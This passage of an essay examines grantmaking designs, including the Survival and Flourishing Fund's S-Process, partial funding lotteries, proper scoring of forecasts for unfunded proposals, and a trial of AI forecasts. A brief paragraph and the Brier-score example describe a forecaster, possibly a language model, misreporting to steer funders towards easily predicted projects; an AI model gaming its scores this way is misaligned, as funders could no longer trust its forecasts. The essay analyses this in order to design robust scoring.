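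| First-dollar value | Steady project | Odd project |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 4 | 9 |
| Second recommender | 6 | 0 |
| Third recommender | 6 | 0 |

The enthusiast gives all $50,000 to the odd project, since even the last dollar is worth 6.75 on the enthusiast's curve. The other two together give $100,000 to the steady project. If the software averaged the three curves instead, the odd project would get nothing, because its first dollar would be worth 3, while the steady project's next dollar would still be worth 3.33 after it had received the whole $150,000.

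The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) says its system is deliberately designed to generally favour projects "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund". In 2025, its recommenders worked in three tracks. The fund recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of which $1,561,000 came from the three people on the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the six on the Main Track. The fund also ran a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves, which gave the institute nothing. That doesn't prove that most recommenders disliked the institute, because the simulated recommender's money may have gone elsewhere once others had covered the institute's needs. The published figures don't show how much each person on a track contributed.

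The same freedom allows funding for projects that some recommenders oppose. The company Ovelle Bio was recommended for $667,000, even though at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed the recommendation. A funder worried about harmful projects could let evaluators object to a project because it poses a serious risk, but not merely because they expect it to fail.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026, offers a version of the S-Process to any donor giving at least $100,000 a year. Its founder, Habryka (2026), explains in *Lightcone Commons* how donors share a project's cost. If one would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. Nobody can veto another donor's grant. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges 3%.

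Forecasts could help recommenders draw their curves. If the curve is a straight line and a project can use $100,000, then once it has received $50,000, the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. If the applicant persuades a recommender that the project can use $200,000, that same dollar is worth three quarters as much as the first. Applicants therefore gain by claiming they could use more money. Forecasts at several funding levels, like those in FutureSearch's trial, would help recommenders check such claims.

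An AI forecaster could also act as a recommender with a small budget of its own, if someone supplied estimates of what success would be worth. SFF already used a simulated average to allocate $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the total. The model could support projects that people had overlooked but couldn't block the ones they liked. A funder without such software could get some of the same protection by reserving four of its 40 grants for projects with one strong supporter. That supporter would have to record a probability and the reasons for it.

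### Drawing lots among close cases

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak applications and the funder picks at random from some or all of the rest. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used one for its Small Research Grants since 2022. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the Academy then picks at random from those that pass.

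According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% of applicants pass the threshold in each round. The number of applicants has risen by about 70%. In its 2025 awards announcement, the British Academy reported 212 grants from 1,200 applications. If the usual 60% passed the threshold, each of them had about a 29% chance of winning a grant in the draw.

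People of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications before the British Academy introduced its lottery and 19% afterwards. Their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Most of that rise therefore seems to come from a change in who applied rather than in how the academy chose among them. In *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (Times Higher Education, 2025), the academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants had become more accepting of the result.

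The British Academy wanted to reduce the burden on assessors, but they now have far more applications to check, so their total work may not have fallen. The academy also can't yet say whether the research got better or worse. The grants last up to two years, and it extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out.

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among applications near the funding line that its panels can't separate. Its researchers developed a statistical method that turns reviewers' scores into a range of plausible ranks for each application. An application enters the draw if its range crosses the funding line. A funder could use forecasts to choose applications for a draw in the same way, but ranges based only on repeated runs of one model would be too narrow because those runs share most of their errors.

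Germany's Volkswagen Foundation combined a jury with a lottery in Experiment!, a programme for daring research ideas. The jury removed unsuitable applications and chose its favourites, and a draw then selected more winners from the remaining good ones. A funder can later compare the two groups. If the jury's favourites do no better than the lottery's winners, the jury could skip its most difficult choices.

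A funder can choose by lottery among proposals with similar forecasts and lose few successes. Suppose 40 proposals have forecasts spread evenly between 35% and 45%, and the funder can support 20. If the forecasts are perfectly accurate, choosing the top half gives an average success rate of 42.5%, compared with 40% for a lottery, which is a difference of half a success over 20 grants. The loss would be larger if the proposals differed greatly in value, so the funder should group them by expected value where it can. When several funders use the same forecaster, they are likely to reject the same proposals, and separate lotteries would give some of those proposals another chance.

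### Forecasts that nobody can check

A funder can find out what a project achieves with a grant only by making the grant. If it rejects 160 of 200 proposals, it can't check the forecasts of what those 160 projects would have achieved with funding.

Scoring forecasts only on funded projects can reward dishonesty. Suppose a funder backs whichever of two projects has the higher forecast, then judges the forecaster by its Brier score on that project, where lower is better. The forecaster believes that project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance. If it reports both honestly, the funder chooses A, and the expected score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it says 5% for A, the funder chooses B, the false forecast for A is never tested, and the expected score improves to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

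In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the highest forecast, no scoring rule that treats success and failure symmetrically, including the Brier score, gives forecasters the right incentives. They constructed an asymmetric rule that works for a single forecaster, but in a market with several forecasters, someone can always gain by exaggerating the chances of an inferior option.

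In the solution that Yiling Chen and colleagues found, where every option has some chance of selection, the decision-maker divides the score of the chosen option by that chance. If an option has probability π of selection and its forecast has an expected penalty of B, the forecaster's expected penalty for it is

π × (B ÷ π) = B.

The chance of selection cancels out, so the forecaster can't gain by influencing the decision. Suppose the funder in the example chooses the project with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time. Honest forecasts now have a total expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Forecasting 5% for project A raises the total to 0.54, even though B becomes the likely choice.

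A lottery among the middle-ranked proposals supplies this randomness for part of the portfolio. Suppose the funder supports the top 20 proposals, draws 20 winners from the next 40 and rejects the other 140. Each proposal in the draw has a 50% chance, so each winner's score counts double. If the funder also follows the losers, it can compare similar projects with and without a grant and estimate the effect of funding.

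A forecaster could still avoid being scored on a doubtful project by ranking it in the bottom 140, where forecasts remain unchecked. To close this gap, the funder could fund two proposals drawn at random from that group, giving each a 1-in-70 chance. But each result would then count 70 times, so one surprise could dominate the forecaster's record. A wider middle band would give steadier scores but leave more decisions to chance.

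A language model has no financial stake in its answer to a single question, but its seller wants a good forecasting record. Training a model only on funded grants could also reward forecasts that steer funders towards projects whose results are easy to predict.

### A trial a funder could run

To test whether forecasts improve grants, a funder could randomly split its proposals into two halves with equal budgets and show grantmakers the forecasts for only one half. It would record forecasts for the other half but keep them hidden. Before the round opened, the funder would decide which outcomes to measure, when to measure them, and who would settle unclear cases.

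Two or three years later, experts would judge the value of each project's work without knowing its forecast or which half it came from. Milestones alone would not be enough, because the forecast-guided half might reach more of them simply by containing easier projects. The experts should also review a sample of rejected proposals, in case either method missed something important.

A funder would need about 712 grants, 356 in each half of the trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Coefficient Giving would need about three and a half years to make that many technical AI safety grants at its 2025 rate. A funder that accepted the same share of applications as grantmaking.ai did would need about 12,500 applications. With 100 grants in each half, the success rate would have to rise from 30% to about 49% for the trial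 to have the same chance of detecting it.

A smaller funder could concentrate on the decisions that the forecasts change. Grantmakers would decide on each proposal as usual, then see the forecast and decide again. Suppose the two resulting lists of grants share 70% of their projects. If the second list succeeds 10 percentage points more often overall, the success rates of the 30% that differ must be 33 points apart. If the projects that appear only on the first list succeed 20% of the time, about 32 grants unique to each list would be enough to detect that gap. The funder would pay for every project on either list, about 139 in total instead of 712.

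Experts' ratings can also provide more information than a record of success or failure. Suppose forecasts improve the true quality of funded work by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect. Detecting it would take about 63 grants in each half if the ratings were perfectly reliable, or 63 divided by the reliability if they were not. If the experts were as reliable as the Research Council of Norway's reviewers, each half would need about 273 grants with one rating per grant, or 134 with three. Experts may agree more about finished work than about proposals, which would reduce these numbers.

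Even one round with 40 grants would show how many hours the forecasts save and which kinds of project gain or lose from their use. Several funders could then combine their results if they had agreed on the same outcomes and method beforehand.
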